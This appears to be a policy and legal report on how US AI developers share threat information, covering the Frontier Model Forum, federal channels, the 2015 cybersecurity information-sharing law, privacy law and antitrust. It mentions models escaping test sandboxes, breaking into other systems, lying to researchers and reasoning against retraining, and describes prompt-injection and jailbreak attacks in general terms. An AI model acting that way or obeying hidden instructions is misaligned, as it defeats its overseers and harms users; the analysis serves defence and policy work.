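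Developers have unusually strong reasons to share information about distillation. In the bank example, the first bank gained nothing directly from its warning, whereas American developers all lose when a foreign competitor copies their work cheaply. Disclosing distillation also makes them look like victims. They have much less reason to tell each other about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a weapon, so their cooperation against distillation is weak evidence that they would share more embarrassing information.

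### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. All its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after the Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

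Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what the agreement covers:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, including information about who is behind them
- capabilities of concern, such as those useful for mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, and models' ability to act autonomously

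Members may use the information they receive only for listed purposes, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and conducting safety research. For example, a member that learns of a weakness in a competitor's model may fix the same weakness in its own, but may not use the information in a sales pitch.

The agreement covers weaknesses and dangerous capabilities well. It covers misuse less completely because it defines threats as attacks on models. Fraudulent accounts set up for distillation probably count as threats, since they involve unauthorized access. A paying customer's use of a model to write convincing scam emails may not qualify, unless the customer had to defeat a safeguard. Dangerous model behavior has no category of its own. A developer could report an incident as evidence of a model's autonomy, but the agreement covers capabilities rather than incidents.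 The Forum does say voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports do.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. The Forum had also used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

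The Forum has not described any specific improvement or any attack that a warning stopped, and it has given no figures. It is judging its own work, and its members have an interest in showing that voluntary sharing succeeds. Inspectors general reviewed AIS, but nobody outside the Forum reviews its members' sharing.

Accounts of what the members do about distillation seem to conflict. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. In June, Meserole told Congress that because of antitrust law, members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security says that American companies are not working together to stop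 it.

All three can be right if the companies exchange signs of distillation but do not plan a joint response. OpenAI might tell Anthropic that a proxy service is behind a set of accounts, and each could then ban the accounts on its own. But an agreement that none of them will sell to the service resembles a boycott.

### Direct contacts and published reports

Developers also share threat information outside the Forum. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". This kind of sharing can include companies that have signed no agreement, but it depends on staff knowing each other and on each company's lawyers. According to Just Security, in-house lawyers don't feel able to let researchers simply call their counterparts at a competitor. A security team that finds a jailbreak may therefore have to wait for legal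 advice before warning other companies.

Published threat reports avoid most of this difficulty, because a developer that tells everyone is not making a private arrangement with a competitor. Anthropic and Google publish accounts of how criminals and governments have misused AI. Anthropic's August 2025 report, for example, described unsophisticated criminals who used AI to write ransomware, which they then sold. Such reports also reach small developers, foreign companies and researchers, who have no access to the Forum.

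Attackers can also read these published reports, so developers leave out much of what a defender would need. Anthropic's report on distillation gives totals, methods and one approximate prompt, but no network addresses or payment details. Another developer can learn from it what a campaign looks like, but cannot use it to find the campaign's accounts on its own platform. Developers also decide which cases to publish and when.

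### The government's channels

Federal agencies have set up or proposed several places where AI developers could bring information, and each handles a different part of it.

| Channel | Main purpose | State |
|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Exchange of AI security threats across industries | Draft memo in February 2026 |
| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Finding and fixing software flaws | Launched in July 2026 |
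| ANCHOR-CI | Group discussions between infrastructure companies and the government | Established, without its predecessor's legal protections |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Operating under voluntary agreements |

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would be the closest equivalent to the bodies the 2015 Act supports. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for creating it and assigned that task to the Department of Homeland Security, together with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry (Cybersecurity Dive). Developers could use it to exchange threat information and brief the government, which could then warn hospitals or power companies about new kinds of malware and weaknesses in AI models.

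Progress has been slow. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no launch date. He also said the government did not want to duplicate what companies already had (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)).

*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's center (IT-ISAC), makes the same argument, and Meserole told Congress that building on trusted relationships would be quicker than starting new institutions. Both speak for organizations that a new center might compete with. But the Forum was already exchanging jailbreaks when the AI-ISAC existed only in a memo, which supports their point about speed. An AI-ISAC could, however, offer a regular connection to the hospitals, banks and utilities that attackers target,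 which the Forum does not.

Meanwhile, an executive order of June 2026 created a narrower body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Secretary of the Treasury, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them, and helps decide which to patch first. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considers it similar to the proposed AI-ISAC. The White House announced the launch in July as a way to bring together AI developers and providers of essential services (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)).

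The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, deals with flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI models discover. If a model finds a flaw in software that banks use, the clearinghouse can help get it patched. Its stated tasks do not include jailbreaks, fraudulent accounts or a model's escape from a test. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much even for software flaws, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first.

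ANCHOR-CI is a council for discussion that replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which companies and officials had met since 2006. Andersen said the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and give a voice to operators that had no clear place in the old one. It could in principle host a group on AI, where developers and utilities could discuss how a new model changes the threat to power plants, but it would be poorly suited to sending another developer a list of accounts within the hour.

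The old council gave participants legal protections that let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The notice establishing ANCHOR-CI omits these protections. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health industry's ISAC, said that companies had relied on the protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. The 2015 Act can still protect a cyber threat indicator that one company shares with another, but a general conversation about weaknesses and plans covers much more than indicators. AI developers would probably miss the old protections more than most companies, because much of what they know is not an indicator.

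The most developed channel for sharing threat information covers dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Because the Center runs its own tests, the government does not have to rely on what developers choose to report. But each agreement covers only one company, so what the Center learns about one model does not automatically reach other developers. Tests before release also cannot identify who misuses a model afterwards. Meserole asked for clearer rules on when the public could obtain information that developers volunteer to agencies. Fear of such disclosure was one of the concerns that led to the 2015 Act.

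In October 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). On November 12, its members discussed possible approaches to national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. EconoTimes, relaying a Reuters report, does not describe any decision.

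CISA has had no visible part in the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. A developer that wanted to report a serious case of misuse in late 2026 would therefore have to choose among CISA, the FBI, the Treasury's clearinghouse and its own contacts at the Commerce Department.

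### Who is left out

The Forum's six members are all large American companies. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models. That would still exclude most small companies, which can least afford lawyers to review each contact with a competitor. Attackers and distillers have reason to target the capable model with the weakest defenses, so companies outside the Forum may need its warnings most.

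Designated critical infrastructure sectors have councils and agencies assigned to them, but AI is not one of these sectors. In August 2026, a report proposed making it one, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give developers access to a range of federal services.

When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer cannot ban their accounts or examine their prompts, so it has few signs of misuse to share. The developer can still learn about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities from others, but it can be sure a fix will reach every copy only if it makes the fix before release.

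Foreign developers are the hardest to include. A European company may face the same fraudulent accounts as an American one, but Meserole noted that companies lack clear guidance on what security information they may share under export control law. The Chinese companies accused of distillation also develop powerful models and may discover jailbreaks or dangerous behavior that matter to everyone. But American developers are unlikely to give them indicators that would show how to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026)). Under such an arrangement, a warning from a Chinese laboratory would have to pass through both governments before it reached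 an American laboratory.

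## Does the 2015 Act already cover AI threats?

The 2015 Act covers some AI threats, although Congress did not write it with AI in mind. Its definitions depend on the target of the harm, whatever the technology. A company that warns others about an attack on a computer system or its data can get the Act's protections, including when the target is an AI model or the attacker used one. A warning that a user has asked a model for help with a biological weapon gets no protection, because the danger is to people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Act covers distillation and a model's own unauthorized actions.

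### What makes an AI problem a cybersecurity threat

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions*, a threat must involve a possible "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" an information system or the information in it. Both "unauthorized" and "adversely impact" cause difficulty for AI developers.

"Unauthorized" is harder to apply to a customer than to an intruder, because a developer that sells access to its model permits a wide range of prompts, including unusual ones. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice distinguish hacking from authorized activities that happen to do some harm, such as using a lot of bandwidth.

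The effort must also threaten the system's security, confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information stays with the people who are supposed to have it. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the system or its data, and availability means that both remain usable. If the effort threatens none of these, it is not a cybersecurity threat under the Act, however much damage the model's answers do elsewhere.

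The definition also excludes an action that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service. The two departments read this exclusion as removing only conduct that already fails the rest of the definition, which gives it almost no effect. Courts usually try to give every clause some effect, so a judge might instead read it to mean that breaking the terms cannot by itself make someone's use of a system unauthorized. Under that reading, a person who used a chatbot under her own name for a forbidden purpose would still be an authorized user, while a person who got in with a stolen password would be unauthorized whatever the terms said.

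The section also does not define "consumer". In ordinary English, a consumer buys something for personal use, but many heavy users of AI models are businesses with commercial contracts. A developer could argue that the exclusion does not apply to these businesses, but it would still have to show that their conduct met the rest of the definition of a cybersecurity threat.

Information can also qualify without any threat if it describes a *security vulnerability*, meaning any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help to defeat a security control. Nobody needs to have exploited the weakness. But a security control must protect a system or its information, which limits the Act's use for jailbreaks. A safeguard that stops a model from revealing another customer's files fits that definition, but one that stops it from explaining how to grow a pathogen protects people,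 so a jailbreak that defeats the pathogen safeguard may not expose a vulnerability in the Act's sense.

The table applies these definitions to six cases.

| Case | Does the Act cover it? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Clearly | "Confidentiality" of information "stored on" a system |
| Hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent | Clearly, in most cases | "Unauthorized" remote "use of" a system |
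| Accounts using a model to attack a third party's computers | Clearly, for the attack itself | An action "on or through" one system that threatens any other |
| Distillation campaign | Arguable | "Unauthorized", "confidentiality" and "solely" |
| User seeking help with a biological weapon | Outside | The effort must be against a system or its information |
| Model taking unauthorized actions on its own | Arguable, and stronger if it breaks into somebody else's system | "Effort", which may or may not require a human attacker |

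### Attacks on models and attacks with models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An intruder who copies them from a developer's servers has taken confidential information from an information system, and the two departments say the definition clearly covers theft of information. The developer can share the intruder's addresses, the flaw that let the intruder in, and a description of what was taken, such as which model's weights.

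The thief may be an employee with permission to open the files. The theft is probably still a threat, because that permission doesn't extend to taking the weights home. The developer would normally have to remove the employee's name before sharing the information, but the name might relate directly to the threat if the employee were now applying for jobs at other laboratories.

Hidden instructions are a newer kind of attack on AI agents, which are models that act for their users, for example by reading email and booking travel. An attacker can put text on a web page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, that instructs any visiting agent to forward its user's messages. If an agent follows the instruction, the attacker gains control of a system without the owner's permission, which is close to the statutory definition of *malicious cyber command and control*. The agent's tendency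 to follow such text is also a software attribute that helps defeat a security control, so a researcher could share the weakness under the Act before anyone exploited it.

Another item on the list of indicators, which Congress wrote to describe phishing, covers tricking "a user with legitimate access" into letting an attacker in. An AI agent tricked in the same way may not be a "user", but a developer doesn't have to settle this, because information about the attack qualifies under the other items.

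Some hidden instructions are less serious. If a seller hides instructions in its web page to make shopping agents recommend its toaster, the seller has arguably interfered with the integrity of the agents' work, but it hasn't taken anything or broken into a system. A court might consider this deceptive advertising.

The Act covers the use of a model to attack a third party's computers, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because the attack threatens the victim's systems. The threatened system does not have to belong to the company that shares the warning. The Act's exclusion for conduct that solely violates terms of service does not apply, because the attackers broke Anthropic's terms and also attacked other people's computers. A developer can therefore share the attackers' network addresses, the malicious code the model wrote for them and their method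 of attack.

The Act does not cover everything a criminal does with a model. If a fraudster has a model write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, the emails are an indicator, because they are a method of getting past a security control. If the same fraudster has it write love letters that persuade people to send money, no information system is harmed, and the Act would not protect a warning to other developers. The Act's coverage of early planning is also doubtful. A question about how a known software flaw works may come from an attacker, a student or the engineer who has to fix it, and the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes activity that the First Amendment protects.

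### Distillation

A developer that wants protection for a warning about distillation would begin with the fraudulent accounts. Proxy services opened them under false pretenses, replaced them after bans and got around Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China. Permission obtained by fraud is arguably no permission, and identity checks, bans and regional blocks are arguably security controls that the services defeated. The distillers then extracted the model's abilities, which the developer meant to keep. On this reading, the false identities make the access unauthorized independently of the terms of service, so the exclusion does not apply.

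The opposing argument is that the model did what it does for every customer: it answered prompts, which is the service the developer sold. Nobody copied the weights, altered the system or stopped it from working. The developer objects to how the buyer later used the answers, which only the contract forbids. If the buyer only broke the contract, there was no threat under the Act.

The distillers' use of false identities helps the developer prove that the access was unauthorized, but not that it harmed confidentiality, because the answers were not secret, at least individually. The developer's argument would be stronger if it kept its model's internal reasoning hidden and the distillers tricked the model into revealing it, because they would then have obtained information withheld from all customers. The argument would be weakest against a university group that distilled a model openly, using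 a paid account in its own name.

A developer might therefore have some confidence that signs of fraudulent accounts count as indicators, but much less that the pattern of questions does. CNAS has proposed that Congress settle the matter by explicitly protecting indicators of distillation, including unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction. There would be little need for this change if the Act already clearly covered them.

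### Help with a biological weapon

A user who asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious threatens people, not computers. A warning about that user also fails the Act's separate requirement of a cybersecurity purpose, because it is meant to protect human life. The user's request may even be lawful speech.

The argument for coverage is slightly stronger if the user got an answer by using a jailbreak to defeat a safeguard. The developer could then say that the user compromised the system's integrity by making it do something its owner had forbidden. But this reading would make nearly every broken rule an attack on integrity, and it fits poorly with a definition of security controls that is about protecting systems and their information. Even if a court accepted it, the developer could share the jailbreak but would find it harder to justify sharing the user's identity and apparent plan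 as "necessary to describe or identify" a flaw in software.

The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction in its list of purposes for which agencies may use shared information. That list governs only what officials do with information that already qualifies, so a developer cannot rely on it to share a conversation about pathogens under the Act.

### A model that acts on its own

To Hugging Face, the break-in by OpenAI's models looked like any other intrusion. The Act's definition of a threat refers to an action that may lead to an unauthorized effort, without mentioning a human being or a motive. Two items on its list of indicators use the word "malicious," but Congress defined both by the method used and did not require ill intent.

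A skeptic would reply that an "effort" implies someone trying to do something. A server that overheats and destroys its data makes no effort, and a model that accidentally enters an unsecured system may be more like that server than like a human intruder. Whether a model's actions count as an "effort" may depend on the facts. A model that searched for a way out of its test environment, found one and used stolen credentials would fit the word better than one that sent data to the wrong address.

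The developer can avoid the problem with a second argument. A sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test models, is a security control. A model's tendency to look for ways around it is arguably an attribute of software that could help to defeat the control, and therefore a security vulnerability. Another item on the list covers the harm from an "incident", which the statute defines as an "occurrence" that jeopardizes a system without lawful authority, and an occurrence does not require an attacker.

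These arguments weaken when the model stays inside its developer's own systems. If a model deletes files using permissions its developer gave it, the dispute is over whether it had authority to use them that way. If it lies to a researcher about how well an experiment went, it may have damaged the integrity of the results. If it only reasons that it would like to avoid retraining, it has done nothing to any system, and a report of that reasoning is probably outside the Act, even though other developers might learn more from it than from a report of another stolen password.

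### The government's own reading

The government's most specific statement on AI is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. It is a voluntary guide for companies that share information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's partnership with industry. About 150 AI specialists helped shape it in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

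Its legal position takes up one sentence. AI-related information has the Act's protection "to the extent the information qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure". This confirms that the Act does not exclude AI-related information, but it does not help a lawyer decide difficult cases. For details, CISA refers readers to the general guidance from the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. According to CNAS, the November 2025 update of that guidance does not mention AI, and companies remain unsure which AI problems the Act covers.

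The playbook's checklist gives a better idea of what CISA considers relevant. In it, the agency asks for the model's name and version, known information about its training data, and the outside systems it may have had direct access to. CISA also asks for the "adversarial prompt" and enough of the model's response to show how the attack worked, so it evidently expects some prompts and answers to count as indicators. But the Act does not necessarily protect every item on the checklist, because a company would still have to show that the item was necessary to describe the threat.

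CISA excluded "AI safety topics" from the playbook, including risks to human life, health, property and the environment. It told companies to handle these under their own procedures. A voluntary guide cannot narrow a statute, but this exclusion is consistent with the Act's text in the biological case. It is less helpful when a model breaks out of a test, because that is both a safety problem and a computer intrusion.

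CISA promised to update the playbook regularly. The announcement of its publication is now in an archive that CISA warns may not reflect current policy.

### Bills that would add AI to the definitions

Congress has renewed the Act several times without changing these definitions. The law firm Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* notes that the February 2026 law left the Act's substance unchanged. Garbarino's ten-year renewal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act* (2025), would change the definitions. As introduced, it would add to the list of indicators a vulnerability affecting a critical or emerging technology, "such as artificial intelligence". It would also extend the item on *defeating* a security control to cover *compromising* one. A jailbreak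 that works one time in ten might fit "compromising" better than "defeating".

The bill would make it easier to share flaws in AI systems, including an agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions. It would do little for the hardest cases because it doesn't change the definition of a cybersecurity threat or the exclusion for terms of service violations. Whether the Act covers distillation would remain arguable, and biological misuse would still not be covered. Several of the bill's other references to AI concern defenders' tools. For example, one confirms that companies may use AI to remove personal information from an indicator.

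Garbarino also offered a version for the annual defense bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), made the same changes to the list of indicators and also added AI owners and operators to those who should receive the government's indicators quickly. The House Homeland Security Committee amended the stand-alone bill before approving it, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *H.R. 5079 (119th)*.

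The AI wording returned in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The part on governing AI developers defines "catastrophic risk" to include help with biological weapons and a model that evades its developer's control, but the part that renews the 2015 Act changes only the items on vulnerabilities and the like. The draft would therefore not protect a warning to a competitor that a user had sought help with a biological weapon.

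CNAS would go further on distillation. It has also suggested that the Act should explicitly cover defensive techniques and procedures, but this would add little because the Act's definition of a defensive measure already lists "procedure" and "technique".

Other proposals do not use the 2015 definitions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI. The House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an antitrust proposal for the 2026 defense bill, has its own list of AI risks, including distillation, biological weapons and loss of control.

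### Sharing what users wrote

A developer's best evidence of misuse is often the conversation itself, and conversations reveal much more about people than network data does. A server address shows where traffic came from, while a chat log may contain a user's symptoms, a draft of her resignation letter, her employer's source code and complaints about her sister, who has not consented to any use of her information. Even with names removed, these details may identify the user. AIS limits this risk with fixed fields, but a long conversation does not fit into them.

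Mistakes also do more harm in sharing AI threat information than in sharing cyber threat information. A bank that wrongly reports an IP address can cause somebody to lose a connection, whereas an AI developer that wrongly reports a biologist's conversation exposes her unpublished research to competitors and perhaps the police.

The main federal privacy law here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It restricts services that let the public send and receive messages and services that store or process data for the public. A chatbot does not clearly fit either category. The user writes to the company's own model, so the company may be the intended recipient of the message, and a recipient can generally consent to its disclosure. The rule for storage and processing services applies only if the customer has not authorized the provider to access the contents to provide other services, so it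 may not cover a developer whose terms allow it to train on conversations. A developer that carries messages among team members or stores a company's files looks more like an ordinary email or storage provider. Because the answer could differ between a company's products, a cautious lawyer will assume that the law applies.

If it does apply, the developer may not disclose the contents of a conversation unless an exception fits. The developer may share records about the customer, such as an address or payment details, with another company but generally not with the government. The exceptions include the user's consent, the protection of the developer's rights or property, and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury.

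The 2015 Act overrides these restrictions for cyber threat indicators. Suppose a user spends several days directing a model to break into a hospital's network. The prompts that contain the method of attack are indicators, so the developer may send them to the hospital, a competitor or CISA despite the Stored Communications Act. The developer must first remove personal details that it knows are unrelated to the attack, such as the user's questions about his divorce. It should send only these prompts, not the whole log. The prompts must also fit one of the specific items in the definition of an indicator, because the catch-all for "any other attribute" of a threat does not override a law that forbids disclosure.

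The Act similarly helps developers find the attack. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which connects companies with security researchers, writes in *Why Reauthorizing CISA 2015 Is Critical to the AI Action Plan* that companies can monitor their systems for threats without risk under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which contains the Stored Communications Act. But the Act authorizes monitoring only for cybersecurity purposes, so a developer that scans conversations for dangerous biology has to rely on its users' consent or on another exception.

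The override does not cover the biological case because Congress limited it to information that meets the Act's definition of a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure. Other information remains under the ordinary rules. Sharing it is not automatically illegal, but the developer has to find permission outside the Act.

In an emergency, the Stored Communications Act lets a developer share a user's messages with the government. If a user appears to be about to release a pathogen, for example, the developer can send the relevant messages to the FBI. The emergency exception does not let the developer share message contents with competitors, even though the user may open an account with one of them an hour after being banned. A user who is only beginning to ask suspicious questions may not present an emergency.

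Congress could close this gap by adding biological misuse to the definition of a threat, but that would also expand the override. Developers could hand over conversations about biology without a warrant or the user's consent, and indicators that reached the government through AIS would go on to the Departments of Defense and Justice. Wyden's objection to the 2015 bill would apply more strongly to this change, because the information shared would be people's questions rather than mainly server addresses.

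### What developers can share instead

Developers can avoid some of these problems by sharing less than the full conversation. A hash of a malicious file works well, because another company can recognize an exact copy without seeing where it came from. A hash of a prompt stops matching when someone changes a word. It also may not hide the original text if that text is short or predictable. For example, someone who receives the hash of a telephone number can hash every possible number until one matches. A fingerprint that recognizes reworded prompts would catch more, but the more of the meaning it keeps, the more it may reveal about what the user wrote.

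Account signals, such as payment details, sign-up patterns and network addresses, are the natural thing to share about distillation, and they contain none of the conversation. But they identify a suspect without giving the reason for suspicion. A developer that receives only a card number cannot judge whether the customer was planning an attack or set off a faulty filter, and a proxy service's address may also carry the traffic of people who have done nothing wrong.

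A company can share a summary that explains a threat without quoting the user's messages. The two departments give the example of a phishing campaign that used its victims' medical information. A company can describe the tactic without disclosing anyone's illness. However, the recipient has to trust the sender's judgment and cannot test its own filters against a summary. The Stored Communications Act may also still restrict sharing a summary of one person's conversation, because the "contents" of a message include information about its substance or meaning. Describing a method that many users have tried is safer than describing what one user wanted.

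For jailbreaks, a developer can often do better by writing and sharing a new prompt that exploits the same weakness. Other developers can then test their models on it without seeing any user's words. An engineer has to spend time writing the new prompt, which may lack whatever made the original work.

None of this works as well for a suspected weapon-maker, because another developer needs to know what the user was trying to do. The first company could send only account signals, on a list that mixes many kinds of misuse, and the second could then check its own records for a match. If it found the same person asking it similar questions, it would have its own evidence for a ban or a call to the FBI, without the first company having disclosed the conversation. But the second company would find nothing if the user had only just opened an account there.

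## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from sharing safety information?

Antitrust law probably lets AI developers share most safety information with each other, but it may forbid them to agree to delay a release. Developers say they cannot always tell what is legal, and that their lawyers advise them to avoid even things that probably are. Some evidence supports these claims, although much of it comes from people who want the law changed.

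### Agreements that courts condemn outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, so a company acting alone cannot violate it. Section 1 does not apply if Anthropic decides by itself to hold back a model that is too good at hacking, but it does apply if Anthropic and Google agree that both will hold back their models.

Courts weigh most agreements under the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering whether the agreement did any good. These are mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of two leading developers that agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford safety research. The agreement would be illegal despite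 its purpose. The Justice Department can also prosecute such agreements as crimes, which helps to explain why company lawyers are so careful.

### Exchanges of information

Exchanges of information between competitors are usually not illegal per se. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that they can make markets more efficient and that their legality depends largely on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

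The Court had found one exchange unlawful nine years earlier, in *United States v. Container Corporation*. Makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the last price they had quoted to a customer. The companies had about 90 percent of the market in their region and sold very similar boxes, so a seller who knew a competitor's price could match it.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court held that competitors may exchange information to protect themselves against fraud. Building contractors had been getting extra cement at a guaranteed low price by overstating what a job required, and the manufacturers compared records to catch them. Distillation through fraudulent accounts looks similar, since the proxy services also lie to several sellers at once.

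The nature of the information helps AI developers, because details of a jailbreak don't reveal prices, but the structure of their industry hurts them. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced models, so a court would scrutinize what they tell each other more closely than warnings shared among thousands of banks. Madhavi Singh writes in ProMarket that the Justice Department now considers that exchanging information can by itself violate antitrust law, even if it does not lead to explicit price fixing.

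### Why safety is a weak defense

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that a court would not excuse an anticompetitive agreement between developers even if it prevented a catastrophe. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued, unsuccessfully, that price competition would lead engineers to skimp on their designs and endanger the public.

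The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that courts applying the rule of reason ask how an agreement affects competition, and that companies cannot defend the agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Congress had decided in favor of competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

If two developers exchange jailbreaks and both then release models that are harder to abuse, their customers get better products, and a court can treat that as a benefit to competition. But if the two agree to slow down because they believe the race to release is making everybody careless, their defense is that competition itself makes products less safe. The Supreme Court rejected that defense from an engineers' association in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978).

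Even Just Security, which supports cooperation, concedes that public safety justifications for such restraints "do not fare well" under the rule of reason. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the engineers' case arguably bars courts from balancing safety against lost competition at all, and fears that a safety exception would encourage companies to offer other social goals as excuses.

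### Four kinds of cooperation

The table places four things that developers might do together on this scale, starting with the safest.

| Act | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a sign of misuse, such as the payment details behind a fraudulent account | Rule of reason, low risk | Agreeing that nobody will serve the customer |
| Sharing safety test results | Rule of reason, low risk for released models | Revealing an unreleased model's general abilities or launch date |
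| Agreeing on a common safeguard | Usually rule of reason, moderate risk | Shutting out competitors or fixing a price |
| Agreeing to delay a release | Possibly illegal per se, high risk | Promising each other to wait when no law requires it |

Signs of misuse resemble the attackers' IP addresses that the antitrust agencies approved of sharing in 2014. The risk arises if developers also agree on whom to serve, because a banned customer could call that agreement a boycott. A court might have little sympathy for a proxy service that lied to open its accounts, but would probably have more for a university laboratory banned by mistake.

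Test results are riskier to share because they describe a product. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. A competitor that saw test results for an unreleased model would learn what it could do before its release. If the model was weak, the competitor might feel less pressure to improve its own, and antitrust law is meant to preserve that pressure. The companies could reduce the risk by reporting dangerous abilities and leaving out general performance, or by having an outside body run the tests.

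A safeguard that AI developers agree to share, such as requiring users to prove their identity before asking a model for detailed help with pathogens, is a kind of industry standard. Standards often help customers, so courts usually apply the rule of reason. But companies have used safety standards against competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire safety association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model code. Large AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a monitoring system that startups could not afford. They would run less risk if they published a standard that any company could adopt than if they promised each other not to sell models that don't meet it.

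An agreement to delay a release restricts output, at least on its face. Felstead examines a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which developers would pause work on a type of model when one of them found dangerous capabilities in it. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk.
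- If the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court may well condemn it per se.
- If each developer separately promises a shared auditor to pause whenever any company's model fails a test, one company's failure still suppresses another's output, although the auditor's independence gives the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

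Developers might persuade a court to hear their reasons for a joint pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among competitors. But the NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. AI developers would have a weaker case, since each can build a model without the others' help.

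Some agreements to delay a release would have attractive purposes. A 2026 executive order calls for giving the government 30 days of access before release, and Just Security describes companies that want to give it more. A company that did this alone would fall behind, so the companies would have to act together. They might also want to limit a new model to trusted customers for a while to keep it from distillers, but this works only if developers of comparable models do the same. In both cases the companies would be agreeing to sell less for a time. The government could remove the antitrust problem by requiring the delay, but it would then have to decide its length and take responsibility for it.

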